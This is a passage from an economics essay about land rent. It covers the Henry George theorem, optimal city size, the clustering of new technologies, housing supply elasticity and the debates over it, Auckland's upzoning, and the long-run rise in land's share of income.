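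Economists call this result the Henry George theorem. In the version that Arnott and Stiglitz derive, people live together to share a public good, such as a park that costs the same however many people use it. At the best population, total land rent equals the cost of the public good, so a 100% tax on land rent, much like George's single tax, would pay for it exactly. James Mirrlees, David Starrett and William Vickrey had independently proved the version in which larger cities are more productive. In that version, the same tax would raise just enough to pay firms and workers for the benefits they bring to others.

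The theorem doesn't depend on the shape of the city. In a long, narrow city, land rent equals the whole commuting cost instead of half of it, but it is still ε times output at the best population. The theorem also holds if plots vary in size or the city spends the wrong amount on the public good. It applies only to differential rent, meaning rent above that of land at the city's edge.

Suppose a new technology raises A by 10% while travel costs stay the same. The best population grows by about 24%, and total output and land rent both rise by 37%. Landowners receive 5% of the extra output, and income per worker after commuting rises by 11%.

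Arnott and Stiglitz showed in *Aggregate Land Rents and Aggregate Transport Costs* that total land rents may fall even after a transport improvement that benefits everyone. If commuting costs in the example city halved and its population stayed the same, the average worker would save $5,000 on commuting and $2,500 on rent.

### Cities that are too big or too small

Few cities are likely to be at their best size. The table shows the example city at four populations. The last column is the income of a worker who rents from an owner living elsewhere, and so gets no share of the land rents.

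| Workers | Output per worker | Commuting | Land rent | Land's share of output | Output after commuting | Left to a renter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | $96,600 | $7,100 | $3,500 | 3.7% | $89,500 | $86,000 |
| 1 million | $100,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | 5.0% | $90,000 | $85,000 |
| 2 million | $103,500 | $14,100 | $7,100 | 6.8% | $89,400 | $82,300 |
| 4 million | $107,200 | $20,000 | $10,000 | 9.3% | $87,200 | $77,200 |

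Land rent is less than ε times output in a city that is too small and more than ε times output in one that is too big. Output after commuting falls by less than 1% when a city is half or twice its best size. Renters would do best in a city of about 400,000 workers, but land rent per worker keeps rising as the city grows, so the interests of renters and landowners conflict beyond that size.

Free movement can make a city much too big. Suppose people can also live in any of many towns with 10,000 workers each. By the same formulas, a worker in such a town produces $79,400 and has $77,900 left after commuting and rent. People will keep moving to the city until renters there are no better off than in the towns, which happens at about 3.7 million workers. Each city worker then produces $27,300 more than a town worker, but spends $18,200 more on commuting and $9,100 more on land. Renters gain nothing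 from the city's higher productivity, landowners receive only a third of the extra output, and commuting uses up the rest.

Land's share in the model is less precise than it looks. Because plots have a fixed size, people can't economise on land by living in towers or spend extra income on larger gardens. Real cities differ in how they grow. In *Urban costs around the world*, Rosenthal-Kay (2024) studied more than 10,000 cities and found that those in developing countries expand outwards rather than upwards, even though their residents face higher transport costs.

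The theorem also requires markets to work well in every other respect. Behrens and Murata (2009), in *City size and the Henry George Theorem under monopolistic competition*, showed that it can fail if firms have some power over prices and lose part of it in larger cities, because too many firms then enter the market. Behrens, Kanemoto and Murata (2015), in *The Henry George Theorem in a second-best world*, derived a corrected version, in which the gap between land rent and what the city needs to spend depends on how much is lost to such distortions. Fu (2025) extended the theorem to cities that change over time, where it applies to the present value of rents if congestion and the benefits people bring to others are correctly priced. Hardly any city sets such prices, so 5% is best taken as a rough guide.

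### Where new technologies start and how far they spread

As in the two-city model, a new technology moves people and rents between cities only if it helps some places more than others. The effect therefore depends on how many places have the technology at first and how long the others take to catch up.

Inventors are much more geographically concentrated than people in general. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, Moretti (2021) reported that the ten largest American clusters contain 69% of inventors in computer science, 77% in semiconductors and 59% in biology. Using patents filed between 1971 and 2007, he followed 109,846 inventors and estimated that they produce 0.0676% more patents when their cluster is 1% larger, so doubling a cluster would raise their output by almost 5%. To show that large clusters cause the difference, he looked at inventors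 who moved between cities, and used changes in the number of inventors in other cities to predict the growth of each cluster.

Both tests contained serious errors. In a comment published under the same title in the *American Economic Review* in July, Wiebe (2026) pointed out that the test based on movers didn't use the change in cluster size that each inventor experienced by moving. A corrected version shows no effect, although mistakes in the records of who moved could be hiding one. In the other test, Moretti's code calculated changes from one city to the next instead of changes over time within each city. With the code corrected, the effect is no longer statistically significant.

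In *Moretti replication published in AER*, Wiebe describes eight smaller problems. After correction, patents from larger clusters are of lower quality, measured by citations, whereas Moretti found the opposite. But the link between cluster size and the number of patents is much stronger in the largest clusters than Moretti reported. Murata and Nakajima (2025), in *Marshall meets Bartik*, used a different method and did find that the arrival of top inventors has a causal effect on local inventors' patenting. The evidence that inventors learn from their neighbours is therefore weaker than it seemed in 2021. The estimates of TFP from wages and rents don't depend on Moretti's study, but they can't show which benefits of clustering matter most.

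The evidence on where technologies begin is firmer. In *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024) searched about three million American patents for phrases that were not in use before 1970 and later appeared in influential patents. They kept the 1,286 phrases described as technologies on Wikipedia, from the barcode reader to machine learning. For each technology, they identified the urban areas that together produced at least half of the early patents. They then found the same phrases in 51 million job advertisements from 2010 to 2019.

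For the technologies that company managers discussed most often with investors, 56% of the pioneering locations are in Silicon Valley or the corridor from Boston to Washington. Five urban areas (San Jose, San Francisco, New York, Seattle and Boston) produced 42% of the patents that mention these technologies, while the five urban areas with the most workers have 19% of the American workforce. Technologies that managers discuss less have less concentrated origins, so the technologies with the largest commercial effect begin in the fewest places.

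Jobs that involve a new technology spread slowly, and their geographical concentration falls by about a third in 30 years. At that pace they would take 82 years to spread evenly across the country, or 54 years if the estimate follows each technology over time instead of comparing older technologies with newer ones. Both figures extrapolate well beyond the data. Employers in the pioneering locations also advertise more of these jobs than the size of the local labour markets would suggest, and that lead would take about 34 years to disappear.

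A pioneering city's lead would take 45 years to disappear in occupations where most people have a degree, compared with 31 years where few do. Jobs that only use a technology spread fairly quickly, while jobs in research, development and production stay near where it began. Hornbeck and Moretti found that graduates also move most readily, so for decades a pioneering city is likely to keep attracting newcomers who bid for its land.

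An early lead in a technology does not guarantee that a city's land will gain value. Rochester, New York, was one of the pioneers of digital imaging, which ruined the film business of Kodak, the city's best-known employer. Kalyani and colleagues could not measure job losses from new technologies because they counted advertisements for new jobs.

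## How far new building can absorb the demand

When people move to a productive city, builders can add homes for them, or the newcomers can outbid the people who already live there. How much of each happens depends on the housing supply elasticity, the percentage by which the housing stock grows when prices rise by 1%. In the two-city model above, this elasticity is the inverse of kb.

### More homes or higher prices

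Suppose a new technology makes people want 10% more housing in a city at the old price, and that each 1% rise in price cuts the amount they want by 1%. If the supply elasticity is ψ, prices rise by 10 / (1 + ψ) per cent and the housing stock grows by ψ times that percentage. If building costs don't change, the whole price rise goes to land. The last column assumes that land makes up a quarter of a home's price.

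| Supply elasticity | Home prices | Housing stock | Land prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10% | 0% | +40% |
| 1.5 | +4.0% | +6.0% | +16% |
| 3.6 | +2.2% | +7.8% | +9% |

The last two elasticities are close to the averages economists have estimated for the half of American metropolitan areas where building is harder and the half where it is easier. Landowners gain in both halves, but almost twice as much where building is harder.

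These elasticities describe changes over about twenty years. Over a year or two, supply is inelastic in nearly every city because homes take time to plan and build. Supply is also inelastic when demand falls, since houses last for decades and a shrinking city keeps most of them. Glaeser and Gyourko (2025) add that spatial equilibrium depends on the total stock of homes, not the number built each year, because an old house is a close substitute for a new one.

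### Measuring the obstacles

Albert Saiz (2010), in *The Geographic Determinants of Housing Supply*, used satellite maps to measure how much of the land within 50 km of each American city's centre is under water or too steep to build on. He combined this with an index of local planning rules, based on a survey of local officials that he, Joseph Gyourko and Anita Summers published in 2008, to estimate the elasticity of housing supply in each metropolitan area. He found that most of the cities economists consider hard to build in have little usable land.

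Edward Glaeser and Joseph Gyourko compare the price of a home with the cost of supplying it. Suppose a home sells for $900,000, a builder could put up the same home for $450,000 including a normal profit, and an ordinary plot would cost $100,000. If anyone could build, competitors would add homes until the remaining $350,000 gap disappeared. Glaeser and Gyourko therefore treat such a gap as a sign that rules are holding back construction.

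The gap reflects the scarcity of good locations as well as the scarcity of permits. In the one-centre city above, plots near the centre earn land rent even without planning rules, and that rent would count towards the gap. *Quality, Inequality and Understanding Housing Markets* (Louie, Mondragon and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a standard model, land's share of a home's price generally changes with local incomes and attractions even when there are no such rules.

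Saiz's measure has a similar problem. A coastline limits building, but it also attracts people, so high prices by the sea aren't enough to show that building is hard there.

Cities can also become harder to build in. Miami, Tampa and Phoenix have a reputation for easy building, but between 2000 and 2024 their home prices grew the fastest, fifth fastest and ninth fastest among the twenty metropolitan areas in a leading price index. Glaeser and Gyourko argue that building rules have now tightened across the country.

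### Output lost because productive cities don't grow

If building rules keep workers out of the places where they would produce most, the whole economy loses output. *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation* (Hsieh and Moretti, 2019) uses a spatial equilibrium model of 220 American metropolitan areas to estimate that such constraints lowered American growth by 36% between 1964 and 2009. If the Bay Area and New York had only as much housing regulation as the rest of the country (the comparison described in Econlib's *Immigration and Housing*), it estimates that output would have been 3.7% higher assuming people are somewhat attached to their cities, or 8.9% higher assuming they move freely.

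The figures of 36% and 3.7% are inconsistent. Growth in the data was 0.795% a year, and a rate 36% higher, 1.084%, would compound over 45 years to about 14% more output rather than 3.7%. The economist Bryan Caplan noticed this in 2021. A wiki entry on *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation* sets out his corrections, which also raise the 8.9% figure to 36%. Caplan writes in *Hsieh Replies to Greaney*, on Bet On It, that Hsieh and Moretti quickly agreed with him.

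Brian Greaney (2026) made a more serious criticism in a comment on *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*. When he tried to reproduce the 3.7%, he found that relaxing the rules lowered output in the model, and he traced the discrepancy to errors in the code. He also found that the result depends on the unit used to count population, which is arbitrary. After he changed the model to remove this dependence, relaxing the rules raised output, but only by about a hundredth of the published figure, or a few hundredths of one per cent. Hsieh disputed the criticism in a referee report that Caplan published, but the journal that ran the original article printed Greaney's comment.

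Arithmetic suggests that the truth lies between these figures. A worker who moves adds to national output roughly the difference between what they produce in the two places. If one worker in ten moved across a 15% gap, like the one between Toledo and Madrid, output would rise by 1.5%. For output to rise by 14%, nearly every worker in the country would have to move, unless the growth of the big cities made everyone there much more productive. Hsieh and Moretti are right that rules keeping people out of productive cities waste some output, but their estimates of how much do not hold up.

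### A test across American cities

Most of this research assumes that the measured obstacles explain why some cities build and others become expensive. *Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth* (Louie, Mondragon and Wieland, 2025) tests that assumption for about 300 metropolitan areas from 2000 to 2020. It uses four measures: Saiz's elasticity, a newer elasticity that Nathaniel Baum-Snow and Lu Han built from neighbourhood data, the index of planning rules, and land's share of home values.

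On Saiz's measure, real house prices over the twenty years rose by about 50% in the most constrained cities and by 10% in the least constrained. But the least constrained cities added no more homes than the others, and slightly fewer on three of the four measures. They should have added more if easier building explained the difference in price growth.

To allow for differences in demand between cities, Louie and colleagues measured how much prices and the number of homes grew for each 1% of growth in a city's total income (average income multiplied by population). The table compares the most constrained quarter of cities with the least constrained. The last row shows what the formula above implies for elasticities of 1.5 and 3.6.

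| Measure | Prices, most constrained | Prices, least constrained | Homes, most constrained | Homes, least constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saiz's elasticity | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Baum-Snow and Han's elasticity | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Planning rules | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Land's share of value | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Expected from the formula | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

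Louie and colleagues conclude that income growth had the same effect on prices, and the same effect on the number of homes, whatever a city's measured elasticity. Their estimates for the number of homes support this on the two elasticity measures, where they are precise enough to rule out the expected difference of 0.18. The price estimates are much less precise, with margins of error of about 0.3 either way, so they are compatible with both no difference and the expected one.

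The results for planning rules come close to the standard prediction, and the difference in homes is statistically significant. Louie and colleagues think it is a fluke, because when they compare halves instead of quarters, the effect on homes is small and disappears when they leave out slow-growing cities, and there is no matching effect on prices. The difference between quarters also disappears if the period starts in 1980.

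They then used changes in demand that should be unrelated to local building conditions. One set of tests used each city's mix of industries, winter temperatures and summer humidity. In six of eight versions, supply was more elastic in the supposedly constrained cities. Another test used the spread of remote work after 2019, which raised prices by the same amount in both groups of cities. The estimates of its effect on building permits were too imprecise to compare.

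### The critics and the replies

Salim Furth, a housing researcher at the Mercatus Center, published a critique. Louie and colleagues replied in *Response to Furth (2025)*, which attributes four main objections to him.

One objection to the test is that total income depends partly on population, and a city that blocks new homes will have fewer newcomers. Michael Wiebe, who found errors in Moretti's study of inventors, made the same point. Econlib's *Never reason from a population change* likens the test to arguing that Europeans use little petrol because they drive small cars, when high fuel taxes are one reason they drive small cars.

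Louie and colleagues agree that building limits reduce population growth but deny that this invalidates the test. They argue that a restrictive city will have less income growth, but each 1% should still raise its prices more than in a city where building is easy. They also got similar results using average income or population alone. Their reply is correct in their model, but the results for average income are imprecise. The results for population are hardly a separate test of building, because the number of homes follows population closely everywhere.

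Furth also pointed out that, at the same income growth, prices rose 0.87 percentage points a year more slowly in the less constrained half of cities, by Saiz's measure, than in the other half. That is a large gap when the average city's prices rose by 1.23% a year, and it adds up to about 19% over twenty years.

Louie and colleagues answer that easier building can't be the cause, because the less constrained cities didn't build more. They calculate that the standard view could explain both facts only if something other than prices added about 1% a year to the housing stock in one group of cities and removed about 1% a year in the other, while the total stock grew by only 1% a year. They think it more likely that affluent people increasingly wanted to live in pleasant places that also happen to be hard to build in.

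Their calculation is for a city with no income growth, which is where the estimated elasticities are least reliable. A comparison of typical cities supports Furth more. If the housing stock grows by 1% a year in both groups, elasticities of 1.5 and 3.6 imply that prices rise by 0.67% and 0.28% a year. Supply could then explain a little under half of the gap, as long as demand grew faster in the constrained cities for reasons other than income. Louie and colleagues themselves believe it did.

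Furth's third objection was that the test should concentrate on large, expensive cities. Louie and colleagues found the same pattern in large and small cities. In their comparison of San Francisco and Houston, real prices rose by 2.4% a year in San Francisco while average real incomes rose by 2.2%. In Houston, prices rose by 1% and incomes by 0.8%, so prices outpaced incomes only slightly in both cities.

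That comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because expensive housing can raise a city's average income by driving out poorer residents. Erdmann, in *GIGO from the San Francisco Fed*, argues that this has happened in the coastal cities that most restrict building. If scarcity adds $100,000 to the price of every home, a $100,000 home doubles in price while a $1 million home rises only 10%, so poorer households leave first.

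Furth suggested that supply elasticities may be similar because most metropolitan areas now have similar rules. Erdmann also accepts that they are similar, but thinks building has been hard everywhere since 2008 because stricter mortgage lending caused the construction of single-family houses to collapse. Both explanations fit the years after 2008 better than 1980 to 2000, a period for which Louie and colleagues also found no difference between the groups.

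Louie and colleagues revised *Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth* in February 2026 to treat the number of homes and their quality, which includes location, as separate things. In their August paper, they argue that a city has no single supply elasticity. If residents win a lottery and nobody moves in, they bid up the price of the best homes and the number of homes stays the same, so supply looks completely inelastic. If many poor people arrive, builders add cheap homes and prices hardly change, so supply looks very elastic.

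This undermines Saiz's estimates but also the 2025 test, which assumes that any increase in demand reveals the same supply curve. The evidence is therefore too weak to show that building conditions don't matter, but it does show that the standard measures predict less than most economists had thought.

A San Francisco Fed (2026) letter reports that growth in average income is associated with higher house prices but hardly any additional homes, while population growth is associated with more homes. In the 2025 estimates, a 1% rise in average income went with a 1% to 1.3% rise in house prices. If a technology mainly raises the pay of people who already live in a city, land there can become more valuable even if the city has room for newcomers.

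### What this means for building more

The finding concerns the supply elasticity, which describes how builders respond to a price rise. It doesn't mean that new homes fail to lower prices, though people often read it that way. Building more for some other reason, such as a cheaper construction method, still lowers prices, as Louie and colleagues say in *Frequently Asked Questions*. Suppose the elasticity is 1 in every city and one city permits 5% more homes. By the same formula, its prices fall by 2.5%, and its housing stock ends up 2.5% larger, because lower prices discourage some other construction.

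The fall is smaller if cheaper homes attract people from other cities, and much of the benefit then goes to renters in the places they leave, as in the two-city model. In *Reply to Jason Sorens on Housing Supply Deregulation*, Howard and Liebersohn also found that the effect of income on rents doesn't depend on measured supply elasticity, and stressed that their work is not an argument against deregulation.

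Louie and colleagues doubt that changing the rules leads to much building, and note that a 2023 review by Yonah Freemark found that zoning changes had mixed and mostly modest effects. They accept that rules affect particular neighbourhoods, but suggest that builders may make up for this elsewhere in the same metropolitan area. Even Gyourko (2026), who has spent much of his career documenting the cost of building rules, warns against expecting a large or immediate increase in supply from upzoning (allowing more homes on the same land).

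### Why rezoning can raise a plot's value and lower rents

A plot is worth roughly the sale price of the homes that can be built on it, minus the cost of building them. If a home sells for $600,000 and costs $400,000 to build, an empty plot with permission for one home is worth $200,000. If the city then allows four homes there but not on other plots, prices across the city don't change and the plot's value rises to $800,000. The owner gets the benefit, and renters gain almost nothing.

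If the city allows four homes on every plot, builders compete and home prices fall.

| Price of a home | Land cost per home | Value of a plot with four homes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| $600,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| $500,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| $450,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| $420,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |

When homes sell for $500,000, the plot is worth twice as much as before rezoning, even though each home is $100,000 cheaper. Landowners as a group lose only if home prices fall below $450,000. A rise in the price of rezoned land therefore doesn't show that the policy has failed renters. Owners whose plots already hold a block of flats do worse, because they gain no useful right to build and their flats face more competition.

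Auckland is a good test because in 2016 it allowed denser housing on about three-quarters of its residential land at once. Ryan Greenaway-McGrevy, Gail Pacheco and Kade Sorensen (2021) found that upzoned properties with room for redevelopment rose in value relative to those already densely built. The densely built ones lost value compared with similar homes outside the upzoned areas.

Greenaway-McGrevy and Phillips (2023) found that construction rose strongly in Auckland's upzoned areas, even after allowing for builders who would otherwise have worked elsewhere in the city. Greenaway-McGrevy estimated the effect on rents by comparing Auckland with a weighted average of other New Zealand towns whose rents had previously followed a similar path. Six years after the change, Auckland rents had still risen, but by much less, leaving rents for three-bedroom homes 26% to 33% lower than in the comparison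 group.

The estimates depend on assumptions about what would have happened without the rezoning, and the economists Cameron Murray and Tim Helm dispute that the rezoning caused the building boom. The evidence on relative property values is firmer because it compares properties within one city. The estimated effect on rents comes from a single city and depends on which towns it is compared with, so its size is much less certain than its direction.

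## Why growth of the whole economy can raise land's share of income

Hornbeck and Moretti found that migration between American cities mostly moves rents from one place to another. When a technology makes the whole country more productive, rent losses in other cities don't offset the gains. People on average have more to spend, and the country has the same amount of land. Whether landowners' share of national income then grows depends on what people do with the extra money.

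Adair Turner, a former chairman of Britain's financial regulator, argued in the World Economic Forum's *The surprising link between technology and the price of land* (2014) that as the better-off grow richer, they will spend much of their extra income on land. People can use only so many phones and tablets, and these keep getting cheaper. The better-off compete instead for homes in particular places, which technology cannot make more of. Turner did not test this explanation of rising land prices, but it can be stated precisely.

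### Spending on land when everything else is plentiful

Suppose a country has a fixed amount of land L, and its people also consume an amount C of everything else. The more they have of everything else, the more of it they will give up for a little more space. How much more depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how readily people replace land with other things when it becomes dearer. When C grows by 1%, the rent on a plot rises by 1/ε per cent. Total spending on land, compared with spending on everything else, is then:

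land spending / other spending = k × (C / L)^(1/ε − 1)

The constant k reflects how much people value space. If ε is below 1, the exponent is positive and land's share of spending rises as the economy grows. If ε is above 1, the share falls, and if ε is 1, it stays the same.

In the table, land starts at 10% of spending and C doubles. Workers produce everything except land and receive the full value of what they produce as wages. A separate group owns all the land, and both groups have the same tastes.

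| ε | Rent on a plot | Land's share of spending | Other goods that workers consume | Land that workers occupy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | × 16 | 47% | +18% | −41% |
| 0.5 | × 4 | 18% | +82% | −9% |
| 1 | × 2 | 10% | +100% | no change |
| 2 | × 1.4 | 7% | +106% | +3% |

Rents rise in every row of the table, even where land's share of income falls. Land may therefore keep getting more expensive in a country while landowners' share of income shrinks and workers' share grows.

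Workers can still gain a lot when land's share rises. At an ε of 0.5, landowners' share nearly doubles, yet workers consume 82% more of everything else and give up only a little space. When C grows by 1%, wages rise by 1%, while more expensive land raises workers' cost of living by 1/ε per cent multiplied by land's share of their spending. Workers therefore gain from growth as long as land's share is smaller than ε. At an ε of 0.5, they gain until land takes half of all spending. At 0.25, land's share passes a quarter partway through the doubling, and workers end up about as well off as they began. Landowners can therefore capture the whole gain at the national level only if people are very unwilling to replace land with other things, if land is already a very large part of spending, or if wages stop rising with output, for example because machines do most of the work.

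Small differences in ε have large effects over long periods. Incomes that grow by 2% a year double about every 35 years. After four doublings, or 140 years, land's share would rise from 10% to 64% if ε were 0.5, but only to 18% if ε were 0.8.

### How readily people replace land

Economists have mostly estimated ε for housing, which combines land with buildings. Many have assumed it equals 1, because households in rich and poor cities spend similar shares of their income on housing. Finlay and Williams (2023), in *Housing Demand, Inequality, and Spatial Sorting*, showed that two opposing effects can produce the same pattern. High prices raise housing's share of a budget if ε is below 1, and high incomes lower it if housing is a necessity. Expensive cities also have high incomes, so the two effects roughly cancel.

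Finlay and Williams estimated each effect separately from records of American households' spending. They compared households that faced the same local housing costs, because high earners tend to live in expensive cities, which would otherwise distort the results. When a household's total spending is 10% higher, the share it spends on housing is 2.5% smaller, for example 29.25% instead of 30%. They also found that people buy less housing when it becomes more expensive, but still spend more on it. Finlay and Williams reject both an ε of 1 and the opposite extreme, in which every household needs one unit of housing whatever it costs.

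The formula above leaves out the income effect, which slows the rise in land's share. For a rough calculation, suppose ε for housing is 0.5. American rents have risen about 0.9% a year faster than other prices since 1950, which by itself would have raised housing's share of spending by a little over 0.4% of its level each year. Real income per person has grown by about 2% a year, which would have lowered the share by about 0.5% a year. The share should therefore have stayed almost constant. Monika Piazzesi and Martin Schneider found that American households have devoted a fairly steady 19% of their spending to housing since the war, although other economists think the share has risen. Rising incomes may have hidden the effect of rising rents, so a steady share doesn't show that people easily substitute other goods for housing.

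Land is easier to economise on than housing, because builders can put more floor space on each plot. Suppose land makes up 40% of a home's value, roughly the American figure, and its price rises 10%. Homes then cost about 4% more, and at an ε of 0.5, households want about 2% less housing. If the elasticity of substitution between land and buildings is 1, which several studies of builders support, builders also use about 6% less land for each home. Total land use therefore falls by about 8%, so ε for land is about 0.8. At that value, doubling C would raise land's share only from 10% to about 12%.

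Planning rules can change this result. If builders weren't allowed to use land more intensively, the use of land would fall by only 2%, giving an ε of 0.2. A doubling of C would then raise land's share from 10% to 64% and leave workers worse off. No country forbids all denser building, but the calculation suggests that such rules may matter more for the national division of income than for the division between cities.

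### House prices since 1870

For most of a century, growth did not make housing more expensive. *No Price Like Home* (Knoll, Schularick and Steger, 2017) combines more than 60 sources into annual house prices for 14 rich countries, some starting in 1870. After adjusting for inflation, average prices in the 1960s were not much higher than just before the First World War. They roughly tripled between 1950 and 2012. The timing of the rise varied by country, as did its size, which ranged from 0.4% a year over the whole period in Germany to about 2% in Australia, Belgium, Canada and Finland.

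The early figures are the least reliable. Many come from a few cities and use simple averages, which rise when homes gain running water and electricity and fall when builders put up cheap housing for new arrivals. But the pattern is similar in countries with better-adjusted data and in countries that escaped wartime destruction.

To separate land from buildings, Knoll and colleagues collected construction costs for the same countries. They assumed that a home's price is a geometric average of land and construction costs, with equal weights. Between 1950 and 2012, real house prices rose 3.3-fold and construction costs 1.5-fold, which implies that land prices rose about 7.5-fold. Higher land prices would then account for 84% of the rise in house prices. The share is still 76% if land's weight is a quarter, and it is 92% if the weight is three-quarters.

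These land prices are a remainder, so they include anything that makes a home worth more than its building, including a scarce permit. Knoll and colleagues checked their method against recorded land prices in four countries and found nearly identical trends. They also gathered national estimates of land's share of the value of housing:

| | About 1950 | About 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 13% | 38% |
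| Germany | 17% | 37% |
| Britain | 17% | 54% |
| France | 32% | 59% |
| Netherlands | 15% | 53% |

Starting in 1950 exaggerates the change because land prices had fallen sharply between the wars and didn't return to their 1913 level until the 1970s. Even so, land's share of American home values has roughly doubled since the eve of the First World War, when it was about 20%.

George's view is hard to reconcile with flat home prices in the century before 1950. Output and population both grew strongly in the decades after he wrote, but the average home became no more expensive relative to other goods. The boom after 1950 is equally hard to explain for economists who thought that builders could always find more land at much the same price.

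### Housing and the share of income that goes to capital

House prices can rise without any change in who receives the country's income, for example when interest rates fall. National accounts provide a more direct test because they record yearly income from housing, including the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves.

*Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (Rognlie, 2015) uses these accounts to measure the net capital share in the G7 countries from 1948 to 2010. This is the share of income that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers, after subtracting wear and tear on buildings and machines. Housing's contribution rose from about 3% of income to 9%, while that of all other private business fell from 23% to 20%. Capital's total share rose slightly at workers' expense, and housing accounted for the entire increase.

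Rognlie was responding to the economist Thomas Piketty, who had argued that capital's share rises because rich societies accumulate more and more capital. But each unit of capital earns less as capital becomes more abundant, so accumulation raises capital's share only if capital replaces labour very easily, with an elasticity of substitution above 1. Most evidence suggests a lower value. Rognlie proposed instead that land had become scarcer and homes more expensive to build, which reduced the amount of housing but raised the rent on each home by more than enough to compensate. As in the formula, when people are reluctant to do without something, its owners earn more in total as it becomes scarcer.

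Rognlie's figures include buildings as well as land. If both earn the same return on their value, the net income from housing can be split in the proportions that Knoll and colleagues report. Land made up about half the value of homes in the G7 in 2010, so residential land would have received 4% to 5% of income. The figure for 1948 would have been about 0.5%, but it covers only France, Britain and the United States, and land was a small part of home values in two of them. These estimates are crude, and depression, war and rent controls had held down housing income in the 1940s. Still, the rise from 0.5% to more than 4% is so large that even substantial errors would be unlikely to reverse it, so residential land's share of income does seem to have risen in the decades after 1950.

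### Models of growth with fixed land

David Miles and James Sefton tried to explain both the flat century and the boom with one model in *House Prices and Growth with Fixed Land Supply* (2021). In the model, the supply of land is fixed, but people can live further from their work as travel gets faster. Miles wrote on VoxEU that for prices to stay flat, travel technology has to improve half as fast as the economy's productive potential grows. If population grows by 1% a year and productivity by 2%, travel has to become about 1.5% faster each year.

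Travel speed needs to grow only half as fast as the economy because the area people can reach grows with the square of the distance they can travel. If they can travel 1.5% further in the same time, they can reach about 3% more land, which matches the economy's growth. L then grows in step with C, so land's share stays the same whatever the value of ε. Miles and Sefton present evidence that many countries met this condition between the mid-nineteenth and mid-twentieth centuries, when railways and then cars opened up new land for housing. Travel has improved more slowly since then, and house prices have risen.

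Once travel is improving too slowly, the outcome depends heavily on how readily people replace housing with other goods and builders replace land with buildings. Miles wrote that plausible values for both can make house prices rise faster than incomes for generations, even without planning restrictions. Other plausible values give much milder results, so the model shows that land's share can rise but cannot predict how large the rise will be.

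In the model in *Das House Kapital* (Grossmann, Larin and Steger, 2025), house prices rise because housing uses more land than other industries do and because productivity grows more slowly in construction than elsewhere. In the United States, construction productivity fell by 0.23% a year between 1950 and 2018, while productivity in the whole economy rose by 0.82% a year. On average across the United States, Britain, France and Germany, slow progress in construction accounts for about two-thirds of the long-run rise in house prices, and housing's heavier use of land accounts for one-third.

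In the long run, however, land prices in this model grow exactly as fast as the economy, so land's share of income is constant. In the same four countries, the value of housing rose from about one year's national income in 1950 to almost four years' by 2020. Grossmann and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the post-war shortage of homes and machines. Countries that had built little during the depression and the war spent decades catching up, and more buildings and richer households pushed up the value of land. Starting from 1950 conditions, the model reproduces 84% of the rise in Britain, 70% in France and 63% in Germany, and it produces a somewhat larger rise than actually occurred in the United States.

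If catching up is the main explanation, the increase should fade as the catching-up ends. But land's long-run share is constant in the model because Grossmann and colleagues assume that households always spend the same fraction of their budget on housing (ε = 1). Finlay and Williams's results contradict that assumption, but they also show an income effect that works in the opposite direction, so the assumption may be a tolerable approximation for the United States even if it is wrong about how people behave. The evidence that residential land's share of income rose after 1950 is much stronger than the evidence that it will keep rising.

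### What urban land is worth and where it is

National estimates of land value are uncertain. The usual method subtracts the cost of rebuilding structures from the market value of all private property. It works badly in a slump, when many buildings are worth less than their replacement cost, because it treats the whole loss as a fall in the value of land. For 2009, it implied that all the land owned by American corporations was worth minus $178 billion.

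Albouy, Ehrlich and Shin (2017), in *Metropolitan Land Values*, used 68,756 land sales from 2005 to 2010 to estimate how the price of land changes with distance from city hall in each of 324 metropolitan areas, adjusting for the size and planned use of each plot. Where a city had few sales, they moved its estimate towards the typical pattern for cities of similar land area. They then added up the predicted land value of every urban neighbourhood.

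| | Urban land value | Ratio to GDP | Value by the subtraction method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $30.4 trillion | 2.19 | $16.9 trillion |
| 2009 | $18.2 trillion | 1.26 | $5.8 trillion |
| 2010 | $19.1 trillion | 1.28 | $6.2 trillion |

The two methods cover different land. Albouy and colleagues include the ground under roads, parks and public buildings. If the public owns 40% of urban land by value, as they assume, private owners held about $18 trillion of it in 2006, which is close to the subtraction method's figure. The subtraction method also counts private land outside cities.

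If yearly rent were 4% of a plot's price, land rents would be about 9% of GDP at a ratio of 2.19 and about 5% at a ratio of 1.26. But rents cannot have fallen that far relative to GDP in three years. Most of the change in the ratio came from buyers' expectations and the supply of credit, so the price of land in any one year is a poor guide to its share of income. The six years also include the peak and collapse of a housing boom, and are too few to show a trend.

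The metropolitan regions of New York, Los Angeles, San Francisco, Washington and Chicago accounted for 48% of the value of American urban land but only about 22% of the country's population. The core New York area, excluding suburbs such as those in New Jersey and Connecticut, had a tenth of the value on 1% of the urban land. An acre there was worth $5.3 million on average, compared with $272,000 in Houston and $30,000 in Jamestown, a small town in New York State. If growth raises land's share of American income, the gains will go disproportionately to people who own land in a few cities.

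### Why farmland's share fell

Growth can also lower land's share of income, as it has for farmland. In eighteenth-century Britain and France, farmland was worth four to five years of national income, according to Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014). It is now worth less than a tenth of a year's income in both countries. The 1910 census valued American farmland, without buildings, at about $28 billion, or roughly four-fifths of a year's output. In 2024, farmland and farm buildings together were worth about an eighth of a year's output. Farming produced less than 1% of GDP that year, so the rent on farmland can be only a fraction of 1% of GDP.

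Knoll and colleagues found that the price of farmland in 11 countries had more than doubled since 1900, after allowing for inflation. Over the same period, income per person in rich countries grew by about 2% a year, or roughly ninefold. Farmers who kept their land grew richer in absolute terms, but farmland shrank as a share of the economy, as in the last row of the first table.

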